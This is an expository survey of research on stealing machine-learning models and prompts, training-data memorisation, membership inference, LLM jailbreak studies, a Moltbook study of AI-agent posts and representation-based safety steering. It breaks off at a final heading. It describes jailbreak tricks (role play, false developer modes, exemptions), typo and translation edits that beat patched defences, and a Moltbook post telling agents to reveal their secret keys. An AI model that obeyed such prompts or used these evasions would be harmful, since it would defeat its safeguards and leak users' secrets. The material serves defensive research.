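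The researchers trained four image classifiers to serve as victims. The attacker could send a victim pictures and read the probabilities it returned, but had no access to its training data and didn't know its structure or even what its classes meant. The attacker first sends the victim a large number of pictures from a public collection and stores each with the victim's answer, then trains another network, the "knockoff", to give the same answers.

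For each victim model, the attacker picked 60,000 pictures at random from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Victim's classes also found in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% | 42% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 1% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 15% |
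| 5 stages of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 0% |

Photographs of other things can teach a network to tell birds apart because the victim divides its probability among the 200 species whatever the picture shows. For a white teapot it might give 9% to one of the gulls and 4% to a pelican, which reveals something about the shapes and colours it associates with each bird. Many of the pictures were also partly related to the task, since ImageNet contains plenty of other birds. When a program chose pictures based on the answers so far, it mostly sent the victim birds and other animals, and the copy's accuracy rose to 69.7%.

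The attack also worked on a commercial service that describes faces. With $30 worth of queries, the researchers got a copy with 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. They had no independent test set, so they used the service's own labels after screening them by hand. The figure therefore partly measures agreement with the service.

All four victim models and all the copies also began as networks pre-trained on ImageNet, which may explain part of the attack's success. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) independently retested the attack. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack still worked when the copy had a different structure, provided that both networks were pre-trained. The evidence therefore doesn't show that 60,000 queries can recreate a model trained from scratch, but the condition is easy to meet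 because developers commonly start from pre-trained networks.

Thousands of queries are also few by the standards of this research. Some later attacks generate their own pictures instead of taking them from a public collection, and need millions of queries, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). Knockoff Nets is still a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two attacks.

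### Making the answers less useful

An obvious defence is to reveal less of the model's output, but this also withholds probabilities from honest customers who need them. Orekondy and colleagues tried it on the model for 256 kinds of object, and the copy lost rather little accuracy. When the victim model rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the copy kept 99% of the accuracy it had reached with full answers. It kept 96% when the victim gave only the five highest probabilities, and 76% to 84% when the victim gave only the name of the top class.

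The same three researchers later proposed that the victim deliberately make small changes to the probabilities it returns, calculated to do the most damage to a network learning from them (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019). This multiplied the thief's error rate by up to 85, with what they describe as minimal harm to ordinary users. A customer who only wants the most likely class may notice little, but one who uses the exact probabilities, for instance to decide which cases a doctor should check, gets inaccurate numbers.

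B4B ("Bucks for Buckets") tries to spare honest customers by treating users differently. Dubiński, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues published it in 2023 to protect encoders, models that turn a picture into a long list of numbers for other programs to use. These lists are valuable to a thief because they contain much more information than a class name.

B4B relies on the difference between what customers and thieves ask. A customer who sorts photographs of shoes gets fairly similar answers, while someone who wants to copy the whole encoder has to send pictures of all kinds and gets answers that vary widely. B4B divides the space of possible answers into many small regions, called buckets, and counts how many each account's answers have reached. The more buckets an account has reached, the more noise B4B adds to its answers. B4B also transforms the answers differently for each account, so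 a thief who spreads queries over several accounts can't easily combine the results.

This burdens customers with broad interests. An archive with pictures of all kinds of subjects looks much like a thief, but a thief who only wants to copy the encoder's performance on shoes stays below the limit.

### Getting prompts and pictures out of image generators

A single picture from an image generator may be enough for an attacker to steal the prompt that produced it, and some prompts are worth money. People who sell prompts that reliably produce attractive pictures show a sample picture to attract buyers. In *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023), Shen, Qu and colleagues at CISPA estimated that the 50 leading sellers on PromptBase, the best-known market, sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months for roughly four dollars each. The team tried to work out the prompt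 from the sample.

A typical prompt names a subject, such as a treehouse in a forest, followed by about eleven "modifiers" such as "highly detailed" or the name of an artist. The researchers collected 61,467 prompts with their pictures and trained two programs on them, one to describe the subject and one to recognise modifiers. People reuse the same modifiers, which helps the attacker. Only 1,109 of the 77,616 modifiers in the collection appeared more than a hundred times.

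On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the stolen modifiers scored 0.43, against 0.01 for CLIP Interrogator, one of three existing methods the researchers tested for comparison. But pictures made from the stolen prompts scored 0.80 for similarity to the original, only slightly above CLIP Interrogator's 0.77. The attack's main advantage is that it recovers more of the seller's wording, which matters to a buyer who wants to keep the style and change the subject. As a defence, the researchers added faint, calculated changes to the sample picture that misled their own attack. This defence required strong assumptions about what the defender knows, and it worked less well once the attacker adapted. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a newer attack that withstood added noise and text watermarks.

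Other prompts can make a diffusion model reproduce pictures from its training data. The model normally makes a different picture each time because it starts from different random noise, but for some prompts it repeatedly produces a near copy of the same training picture. This could be somebody's private photograph or a copyrighted work. A company can filter such prompts on its own website, but once it publishes the weights, users can remove the filter.

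In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), from Darmstadt and CISPA, looked for a fix inside the model. They worked with Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, and 500 prompts known to make it reproduce training pictures. Their method, NeMo, searches for the neurons (a network's small computing units) responsible for reproducing these pictures, in the layers through which the text prompt influences the image.

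1. It measures how similar the model's first denoising step is for different starting noise. High similarity is a sign of memorisation.
2. It compares each neuron's activation $a$ for the suspicious prompt with the neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ordinary prompts, by computing $z = (a-\mu)/\sigma$. Neurons with a $z$ beyond 5 in either direction become candidates.
3. It switches the candidates off. If the similarity stays high, it lowers the limit from 5 in steps of 0.25 and also adds the most active neurons in each layer, until the similarity falls to a normal level.
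4. It switches the candidates back on, first layer by layer and then one at a time, and keeps only those without which the memorised picture returns.

Often only a few neurons were left, and sometimes only one. With these neurons switched off, the model produced varied pictures for the prompt instead of the training picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues said that such neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out.

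That caution was justified, as *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that switching off neurons or weights fails to remove the pictures, at least without damaging the model's output in general. The same training picture can be triggered from many different points in the space of text inputs, and these produce different activations inside the network. Different search methods also identify different weights as the source of the same picture. NeMo seems to have blocked only one way of triggering the picture. *Finding DoRI* reports that further training against such triggers worked better, but this takes more computation than switching off a neuron.

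### Memorised text or just old text?

The evidence on membership inference for language models is disputed. Researchers can rarely inspect a company's training data, so many tests used dates instead, counting articles from before the model's training as members and articles from after it as non-members. But newer articles mention newer events, so a program could sort most articles correctly by looking for recent years and names, without ever querying the model. A high score on such a test may therefore have nothing to do with memorisation.

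Duan and colleagues made this objection in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They took members and non-members from the same collection so that the two didn't differ in age. Most attacks then did barely better than guessing. This fits what Salem and colleagues found for the census records. Developers train a large language model on an enormous amount of text and often use most of it only once or a few times, so there is little overfitting to exploit.

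Such averages hide exceptions. Language models reproduce some texts word for word, especially ones that appear many times in the training data, and a difference in dates can't explain a whole page of verbatim text. I think most researchers would now agree that the objection is right about the tests, but it doesn't show that models leak none of their training data.

Another response is to test many texts together. A publisher wants to know whether a company trained on its whole archive, and weak evidence from each article can be combined. Suppose a test on one article is right 52% of the time, which is useless by itself. Over 10,000 independent articles, guessing would give about 5,000 right answers, with a standard deviation of 50. The test would give about 5,200, which is four standard deviations higher and would almost never happen by chance.

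This is the idea behind dataset inference. Maini, Jia, Papernot and Dziedzic applied it to language models in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). The owner supplies the suspect texts and a set of comparable texts that the company can't have used. The test computes many membership scores for each text, uses one part of the data to find the combination of scores that best separates the two sets, and checks on the rest whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. Dziedzic and Boenisch's lab has developed a similar test for image generators.

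An objection similar to the one about dates applies here, because the comparison texts must resemble the suspect ones in every respect except publication. A newspaper's unpublished drafts are less polished than its articles, so the test could detect polish rather than membership and lead the owner to accuse an innocent company. Zhao, Maini, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) therefore proposed generating the comparison texts with a language model and correcting for the remaining differences, but the owner then has to trust the correction. Most of these scores also require the model's probabilities, which many commercial chat services don't reveal, so an owner may need a court's help or the company's cooperation to run the test.

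### Copying language models in 2025 and 2026

Governments are now concerned about model stealing. Developers routinely train small models on the answers of their own large ones, which they call distillation. An outsider who distils a model without permission is essentially carrying out the attack in *Knockoff Nets*, using written answers instead of probabilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Also in February, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a letter to a committee of the US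 Congress. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the American companies themselves of training on other people's work without permission.

US agencies repeated the accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

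These accusations come from competitors and from one of the two governments involved. The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much a rival's model gained from them. Orekondy and colleagues could compare each copy with its victim on the same test pictures, but outsiders would need to know what else went into the rival's training to judge the effect of the querying. There is much stronger evidence that large-scale querying took place than that the rivals' models depend on it.

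The attackers' methods have also changed. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, to extract the "protected reasoning" of its models. This is the text a model produces while working through a task and that OpenAI withholds from users. It is useful for training a copy because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the result. The operators extracted the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, not by breaking into a database.

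Defences that monitor single accounts, as B4B does, work poorly against such campaigns. Anthropic's figures come to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. The US agencies also describe resellers that hide who is querying the model, and automatic switching to another route when a company blocks one. Martindale notes that attackers can also buy conversations other people have had with the model. This is even harder to detect because the accounts may belong to ordinary customers and show nothing suspicious.

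## How are generative models misused, and how is the misuse measured?

People misuse a generative model when they use it to produce text or images that its developer forbids or that harm others, such as a fraudulent letter or a hateful picture. Outside researchers can't count how often this happens, because only the companies have the conversations. They collect what people post publicly, or send forbidden requests to the models and count how many are answered. Yang Zhang's group at CISPA has done both, usually with Michael Backes, the centre's outgoing director, as a co-author.

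### Collecting jailbreaks

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, studied the jailbreaks that ordinary users write and share. The title comes from an early prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, who could "do anything now". Between December 2022 and December 2023, the researchers collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open data sets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks.

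The researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by the users' own labels. On Reddit and Discord, they looked for posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", and one of the websites collects only jailbreaks. The two data sets had no tags, so two of the researchers sorted those prompts by hand. As a check, three people independently labelled 200 random prompts classed as jailbreaks and 200 from the rest. Their agreement was 0.925 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

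The first version of the paper has much smaller numbers because its data collection ends on 7 May 2023. It covers 6,387 prompts, 666 of them jailbreaks, and tests five models. The abstract gives the collection period as six months, although the first and last collection dates are little more than four months apart. For the final version, published at the security conference CCS in 2024, the researchers extended the collection to December 2023, added a sixth model and repeated the analysis. They call the whole system JailbreakHub.

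Many jailbreaks are edited copies of other jailbreaks. To group them, Shen and colleagues counted how many single-character changes would turn one prompt into another, and linked two prompts if they were similar enough. Fewer than 0.5% of all possible pairs were linked. They then used an algorithm to find clusters with many links inside them and few to the outside, and found 131. They use the word "communities" for these clusters of prompts, not for groups of people.

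About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small communities over 42 days, while 24 accounts spread those in each larger community to seven sources over 208 days. The researchers suspect that users share and adapt the prompts that work and drop the rest.

### What the prompts do

The eleven largest communities use a handful of tricks, often several at once:

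- Role play: the model is to play a character who doesn't have to follow the rules. This is the oldest and most widespread type.
- False authority: the prompt claims that a special mode for developers is switched on, or that all earlier instructions have lapsed.
- Two voices: the model is to give its normal answer and then a second one from a character who always takes the opposite view.
- Invented worlds: the prompt sets up a fictional place or an imaginary computer and puts the request inside it.
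- Exemption: the prompt declares this one conversation an exception to the usual ethical rules.

The average jailbreak had 555 tokens, one and a half times as many as an ordinary prompt, and jailbreaks grew longer over the year. But the correlation between length and success was weak (0.16) and could easily be due to chance. Jailbreaks also resemble harmless prompts for role-playing games, which makes it hard for a filter to catch them by subject.

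Most people who write jailbreak prompts seem to be amateurs, and the comments under their posts are often about whether a prompt works at all. But 28 accounts kept working on them for more than 100 days. The most active, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. One community's prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

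### How often the jailbreaks worked

To test the prompts, the researchers needed questions that a model ought to refuse. They took 13 areas from OpenAI's usage policy, such as fraud, malware and tailored legal advice, had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each, and checked the results by hand. They then picked five prompts from each of the eleven large communities, combined every prompt with every question, and asked each combination five times:

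$$13 \times 30 \times 11 \times 5 \times 5 = 107{,}250$$

A jailbreak attempt counted as a success if the answer gave what the question asked for, such as actual steps, rather than a refusal or a general description. For comparison, the researchers also asked the questions without any jailbreak.

| Model | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
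| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column is surprisingly high, which affects how to read the others. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of the plain questions about illegal activity, 52% with the average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. For political lobbying, it answered 97% of the plain questions and 90% of those with a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks made it refuse more often. OpenAI's policy also covers requests that few people would find alarming, such as how to arrange a will to reduce inheritance tax, so the 68.5% doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through. The figures for illegal activity and for fraud, where the rate rose from 1% to 63% with the average jailbreak, are better evidence that jailbreaks defeat safety training. Dolly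 had very little safety training and answered nearly everything even without a jailbreak.

Each model gave 107,250 answers, too many to mark by hand, so an LLM judge, ChatGLM, marked them. ChatGLM was also one of the six models under test. It matched the researchers' own marks on 90% of a sample of 400 answers when its prompt included 15 worked examples, and on 61% without them. Its reported precision and recall imply that it counted about 14% of the failed attempts as successes. But it gave GPT-3.5 a success rate of 5% on plain questions about illegal activity, which is below that 14%, so it must make fewer mistakes with clear refusals and more with half-answers. Rates close to 0 or 100% are therefore more trustworthy than those in between.

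The judge also didn't check whether an answer was true. Some of the jailbreaks tell the model to make something up if it doesn't know the answer, and a confident made-up answer would count as a success.

### What happened when the model changed

The researchers repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The average jailbreak worked 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. For the best jailbreak from the large communities, the rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%. But the November model answered 42% of the plain questions, about as many as before.

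OpenAI seems to have taught the system to recognise the jailbreaks themselves. When the researchers added a blocked jailbreak to a question such as what one plus one is, the model also refused to answer. The researchers had told OpenAI and three other developers about their findings, but the data do not show whether this led to the change.

Small edits were enough to get around the new protection. Random typing errors in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Translating the jailbreaks into Chinese and back, or having another model reword them, also helped. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on the original wording. Three jailbreaks from the smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time unedited.

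Separate filters did little on average to stop jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks the model's answers, lowered the average success rate on the March version by nine percentage points, and two other filters lowered it by two or three. The OpenAI tool did more against the most effective jailbreak, cutting its success rate from 99% to 56%.

### Comparing jailbreak methods

Users write jailbreak prompts by hand, but there are now also methods in which a program searches for a prompt that works. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 methods of both kinds on nine models. They drew up 160 questions in 16 categories from the usage policies of five companies and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the answers.

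Three of the methods were the jailbreaks with the most votes on a sharing website. The most successful, in which the model plays an unscrupulous adviser, worked 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and every time on DeepSeek-V3, but never on Meta's Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, stopped all three prompts completely.

It also stopped most of the automated methods that begin with such a prompt and vary it. One of these was the strongest attack in the comparison, and Prompt Guard cut its average success rate from 87% to zero. Methods that write a new, natural-sounding prompt for each question did worse without defences but held up better against them. With eight defences running together, two of these methods still succeeded 16% and 19% of the time, and a third, which swaps suspicious words for harmless ones, succeeded 36% of the time. These results fit the earlier finding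 about GPT-3.5, since a fixed wording is easy to block once the defender has seen it.

Other results depended on how well a model could process the input. Translating the question into Zulu worked on GPT-4 in 76% of cases but on PaLM 2 in only 1%, probably because PaLM 2's Zulu was too poor to produce a useful answer. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack if its safety training doesn't cover every kind of input it can process.

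The comparison also shows that an attack success rate can mislead without a baseline. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the questions when the researchers asked them directly, but only 26% when they used the attacks, averaged over all methods. Many of the attacks made the model less likely to answer, which a reader could not tell from the 26% alone. Most of the direct questions it answered concerned topics such as political campaigning or pretending to be human, which the companies prohibit but seem to have trained against only lightly.

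Chu and colleagues note that researchers have published more than 200 attacks, so 17 is a small selection. The newest model they tested, DeepSeek-V3, is from late 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's systems.

### Images, chatbots and AI-written text

Zhang's group has studied other kinds of misuse similarly, by collecting a large sample and sorting it with a classifier. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) examines unsafe pictures and hateful memes from image generators, and *UnsafeBench* evaluates the classifiers meant to recognise such pictures. *GPTracker* looks for misuse among the custom chatbots that people build on ChatGPT and share with others. *HateBench* tests whether hate speech detectors still work on text written by a language model. The group has also estimated how much social media text is AI-generated.

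Estimates of this last kind are very sensitive to the detector's mistakes. If a share $p$ of all posts is AI-written, and the detector flags a share $s$ of the AI-written posts and a share $f$ of the human ones, it will flag

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

of all posts. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. On a site where 2% of posts are AI-written, it flags 6.7%, more than three times the true share. Where the true share is 40%, it flags 39%, which is almost exactly right. A small percentage from such a study may consist mostly of errors, while a large one can't.

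Researchers can solve the equation for $p$ and correct the estimate if they know $s$ and $f$ for the site. They usually measure both on a test set, where the human texts may be older, longer or better edited than the site's posts. Posts from before ChatGPT are a useful check, because almost everything the detector flags among them must be a mistake. If the flagged share on the same site rises steeply after ChatGPT's release, AI is a likely cause. But people who read a lot of AI-written text may also begin to write like it, and the detector would flag their posts too.

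### A social network for AI agents

In 2026 the group studied Moltbook, a discussion site that opened on 27 January. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, while people read. The agents run on OpenClaw, software that can give a language model access to the user's files, programs and browser. A hostile post can work as an indirect prompt injection against any agent that reads it.

For *Humans welcome to observe* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues collected the 44,411 public posts from the site's first five days. Two researchers labelled a random 381 of them by topic and by how harmful they were. Their agreement on harm was at first only 0.44, on a trial set of 100 posts, and rose to 0.75 after they discussed the difficult cases and rewrote the definitions. GPT-5.2 then labelled the whole collection, and 92% of its labels on the 381 posts were right.

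By these labels, 73% of the posts were safe and 8% were merely provocative. Another 10% were toxic, meaning they contained insults or hate speech, 7% were manipulative, and 1.4% were malicious. One malicious post was disguised as an urgent system alert and told agents to publish their secret access keys in a reply. About 93% of the technical posts were safe, but only 40% of the political ones were. Malicious posts were most common in discussions of money, usually cryptocurrency, where they made up 6% of posts.

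Jiang and colleagues report that the harmful share of the agents' posts tended to be larger in hours with more posts, with a correlation of 0.77. In the busiest hour, on the afternoon of 31 January, two thirds of nearly 7,500 posts were toxic, manipulative or malicious. They compare this to the way people lose their inhibitions in a mob.

In the study's own data, a single agent, "Hackerclaw", published 4,535 nearly identical posts with slogans against humans, a tenth of the whole collection. It often posted seconds apart, although the site's rules allowed one post every 30 minutes. The busiest hour contained 3,987 of the 4,634 toxic posts from all five days. Without that hour, the harmful share for the whole period drops from 19% to 9%. If Hackerclaw's posts fell in that hour, most of the apparent frenzy was one program repeating itself, perhaps because its owner had told it to.

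The flood also exposes a weakness in the labelling. The spam category explicitly includes flooding, but GPT-5.2 put only 1,496 posts in it. About 3,000 of Hackerclaw's posts must therefore have ended up under other topics, presumably because a slogan doesn't look like spam on its own. The figure for malicious posts is uncertain for a different reason. A random sample of 381 posts would contain only about five malicious ones, so the 92% accuracy is almost no evidence of how well the model recognises them.

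Agents may not have written all the posts, since Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that some people appeared to be posting on the site as AIs. The number of participants is also unclear. One post in the collection contains the phrase "1.5 million of us", but Jiang and colleagues found only 12,684 agents that had posted or opened a forum by the end of January. All this makes it hard to accept Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that the site had passed in days through stages of civilisation that took humans millennia.

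The study is more reliable as a catalogue of what people, or their programs, try to do to agents. *When Agents Talk* (June 2026) went further, sorting the malicious activity on Moltbook into 74 classes and describing two spam campaigns. Jiang and colleagues recorded the number of comments on each post but not their text, so their data can't show whether the attempts worked, for example whether any agent handed over its keys.

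### From counts to harm

What people share on forums may differ a good deal from what they do. Shen and colleagues found their forums by searching for "ChatGPT", so their collection leans towards jailbreaks for it. Somebody who wants help with a fraud has good reason not to post about it, and may not need a jailbreak if the model answers the plain question. On the other hand, many people who share jailbreaks seem to want a ruder chatbot or erotic fiction. The 1,405 jailbreaks therefore come from a part of misuse that researchers can see, and their number is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the total.

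Even more has to happen before an answer leads to harm. The answer has to be correct and more useful than what a search engine would have found, and someone has to act on it and succeed. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't compare the answers with other sources, or judge their quality without expertise in the subjects. A test of harm would have to compare what people manage to do with and without the model, but for many of the forbidden subjects such an experiment would itself be dangerous. Reports from victims, the police or the companies could provide some of the missing evidence.

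The counts are better evidence about defences. If a prompt that anyone can copy from a website gets GPT-4 to answer almost every forbidden question, the model's protection was inadequate at the time, whoever was using the prompt. Such findings become outdated quickly, as the November version of GPT-3.5 showed, so Shen and colleagues planned to update their collection twice a year.

### Collecting and publishing the data

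CISPA's review board did not regard the jailbreak study as human subjects research, because the researchers used public data and had no contact with the users. The researchers reported results only in aggregate and did not try to identify the users. They left child sexual abuse out of the test questions, as did Chu and colleagues.

Some of the sources described as public were only partly so. Joining a Discord server requires an invitation link, although a directory may list that link publicly, and some users had explicitly asked that their prompts not be shared outside the server. I think the researchers were right to collect the prompts anyway, because those users wanted secrecy to keep a known weakness from being fixed. That argument would be weaker for a server where people discussed their health.

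Publishing the jailbreaks is a harder decision. Shen and colleagues released the full set and argued that developers need it to build defences. The prompts were already online, and training a classifier requires examples. But the collection saves attackers from searching 14 sources, and the published tests show which types of jailbreak work best. Telling the developers first reduces the risk for a model like GPT-4, which runs on the company's own computers. It helps much less with Vicuna or Dolly, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using the old version.

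Jiang and colleagues also released their Moltbook data, which they had collected through the site's official interface and within its request limits. But agents can have access to their owners' files and may write about their owners, and one post printed in the paper gives an owner's first name. That person may never have seen the post or agreed to its use as research data.

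## Can a model's own representations be used to judge and steer its output?

Most of the filters in the jailbreak studies are separate programs trained to recognise forbidden content. Kristian Kersting, Patrick Schramowski, Manuel Brack and their colleagues at TU Darmstadt have instead tried to use what a large model has already learned. A model trained on millions of sentences about theft and kindness represents the two differently. The Darmstadt group uses such differences to score texts and pictures, and to steer a model away from output people would object to.

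A model represents a text as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so an embedding works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions.

### The moral direction

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a direction on this map that runs from bad actions to good ones. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They used BERT, an early Google language model trained on books and the English Wikipedia, and worked in four steps:

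1. They chose 54 verbs. Some name actions that most people approve of, such as "welcome", some name actions that most people condemn, such as "murder", and some are neutral, such as "go".
2. They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I murder?" and "Is it polite to murder?", and averaged the ten embeddings.
3. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the straight line along which a set of points is most spread out. They call this line, the first principal component, the moral direction.
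4. To score a new phrase, they computed its embedding and read off its position along the line.

If $\mathbf{u}$ is the phrase's embedding and $\mathbf{m}$ is the direction, written as a list of numbers with length 1, then

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{m}.$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In an invented map with two dimensions and four verbs, the verbs' positions are measured from their average. The line of greatest spread is $\mathbf{m} = (0.8,\ 0.6)$.

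| Verb | Embedding | Calculation | Score | Score divided by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thank | (3.7, 3.4) | 2.96 + 2.04 | 5 | 0.83 |
| greet | (3.3, 0.6) | 2.64 + 0.36 | 3 | 0.50 |
| steal | (−2.8, 0.4) | −2.24 + 0.24 | −2 | −0.33 |
| kill | (−4.2, −4.4) | −3.36 − 2.64 | −6 | −1.00 |

The last column scales the scores so that the most extreme one is −1. A new phrase, such as "borrow a bike without asking", might have the embedding (−1.5, 0.5). Its score is −1.2 + 0.3 = −0.9, or −0.15 after scaling, which is mildly bad.

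Because the analysis uses no labels, researchers can only see which end of the line is the good one from the verbs that end up there. The direction stands out because the researchers picked verbs that differ mainly in how people judge them. With these 54 verbs, the first component accounted for 26% of the variation between embeddings, compared with about 15% for random verbs. The scores obtained with random verbs matched human opinion moderately or not at all.

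### Comparing the scores with people's answers

The researchers asked 29 people in Darmstadt and 234 online workers from ten countries 117 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I kill time?" They rescaled the share of yes answers to run from −1 to 1, like the model's scores. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the Darmstadt group's answers and 0.79 with the online group's, where 1 is the maximum.

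| Action | Model's score | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The first two rows are impressive because a list of bad words would score both kinds of killing the same. The other rows are less impressive. The correlation comes largely from separating clearly good actions from clearly bad ones, and Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the scores predict much less well within each group.

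It is also unclear whether the direction measures morality. The verbs at its good end are "congratulate", "compliment", "welcome" and "smile", which are more pleasant than virtuous, so the score may partly measure friendliness. In a test on 966 pairs of longer statements, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, the more acceptable statement scored higher 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the more acceptable statement is often also the more pleasant one.

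The group then used the score to steer GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. Before GPT-2 added a word fragment, a program tried each likely candidate at the end of the text, scored the result with BERT, and removed those that scored below a threshold. It always kept at least five candidates so that the text could continue.

The test used 100,000 opening phrases, with ten continuations each. Perspective, an automatic detector of rude text, scored the results. For openings that were already toxic, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 71% of the time without the filter and 31% with the threshold at zero. For harmless openings, the share fell from 29% to 7%. The best rival method, PPLM, reached 49% on the toxic openings, but part of the filter's advantage came from the Darmstadt team letting GPT-2 choose among more candidates than the rivals' tests had allowed. This change alone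 reduced the rate without the filter from 87% to 71%.

### Steering an image generator

*Safe Latent Diffusion*, which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, applied a similar idea to images. Their method works inside Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Other Darmstadt researchers later searched the same generator for neurons that trigger memorised images.

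At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once without. The difference between the two estimates shows what the prompt contributes, and the software exaggerates it so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. This is classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the unfinished picture at step $t$, $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the noise estimate without a prompt, and $\epsilon(z_t,c_p)$ is the estimate with prompt $p$. The guidance scale $s_g$ sets how strongly the software exaggerates. (This $\epsilon$ is a noise estimate and has nothing to do with the limits on adversarial changes or privacy loss.)

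Safe Latent Diffusion makes a third estimate, $\epsilon(z_t,c_S)$, using a text $S$ that describes what the picture should not contain. The standard text is a list of 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". The method then subtracts a safety term $\gamma$:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma\big), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

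The estimates consist of many numbers, and the factor $\mu$ decides separately for each of them how much to correct it:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\ s_S\,|\epsilon(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon(z_t,c_S)|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon(z_t,c_S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(The published formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum, but the accompanying text describes a cap at 1.)

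Suppose the estimate for one of these numbers is 0.10 without a prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.35 with the unsafe text. Let $s_g$ be 7, the threshold $\lambda$ 0.01 and the safety scale $s_S$ 1,000. The prompt estimate minus the unsafe estimate is −0.05, which is below the threshold, so the correction applies. Multiplying 0.05 by the safety scale gives 50, which the cap reduces to 1. The safety term is therefore 1 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 0.25. Ordinary guidance would give 0.10 + 7 × 0.20 = 1.50. The safety term changes this to 0.10 + 7 × (0.20 − 0.25) = −0.25, which reverses the direction of the step. If the unsafe estimate had been 0.05, the difference would have been 0.25, which is above the threshold, and the result would have stayed at 1.50.

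A higher threshold makes the method correct more of the numbers, and a larger scale makes each correction stronger, up to the cap. The method applies no correction during a warm-up period, so that the picture's basic composition can form first. Momentum carries part of the earlier corrections forward, including those calculated during the warm-up, which helps when the unwanted content fills much of the picture.

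### What the safety term removed

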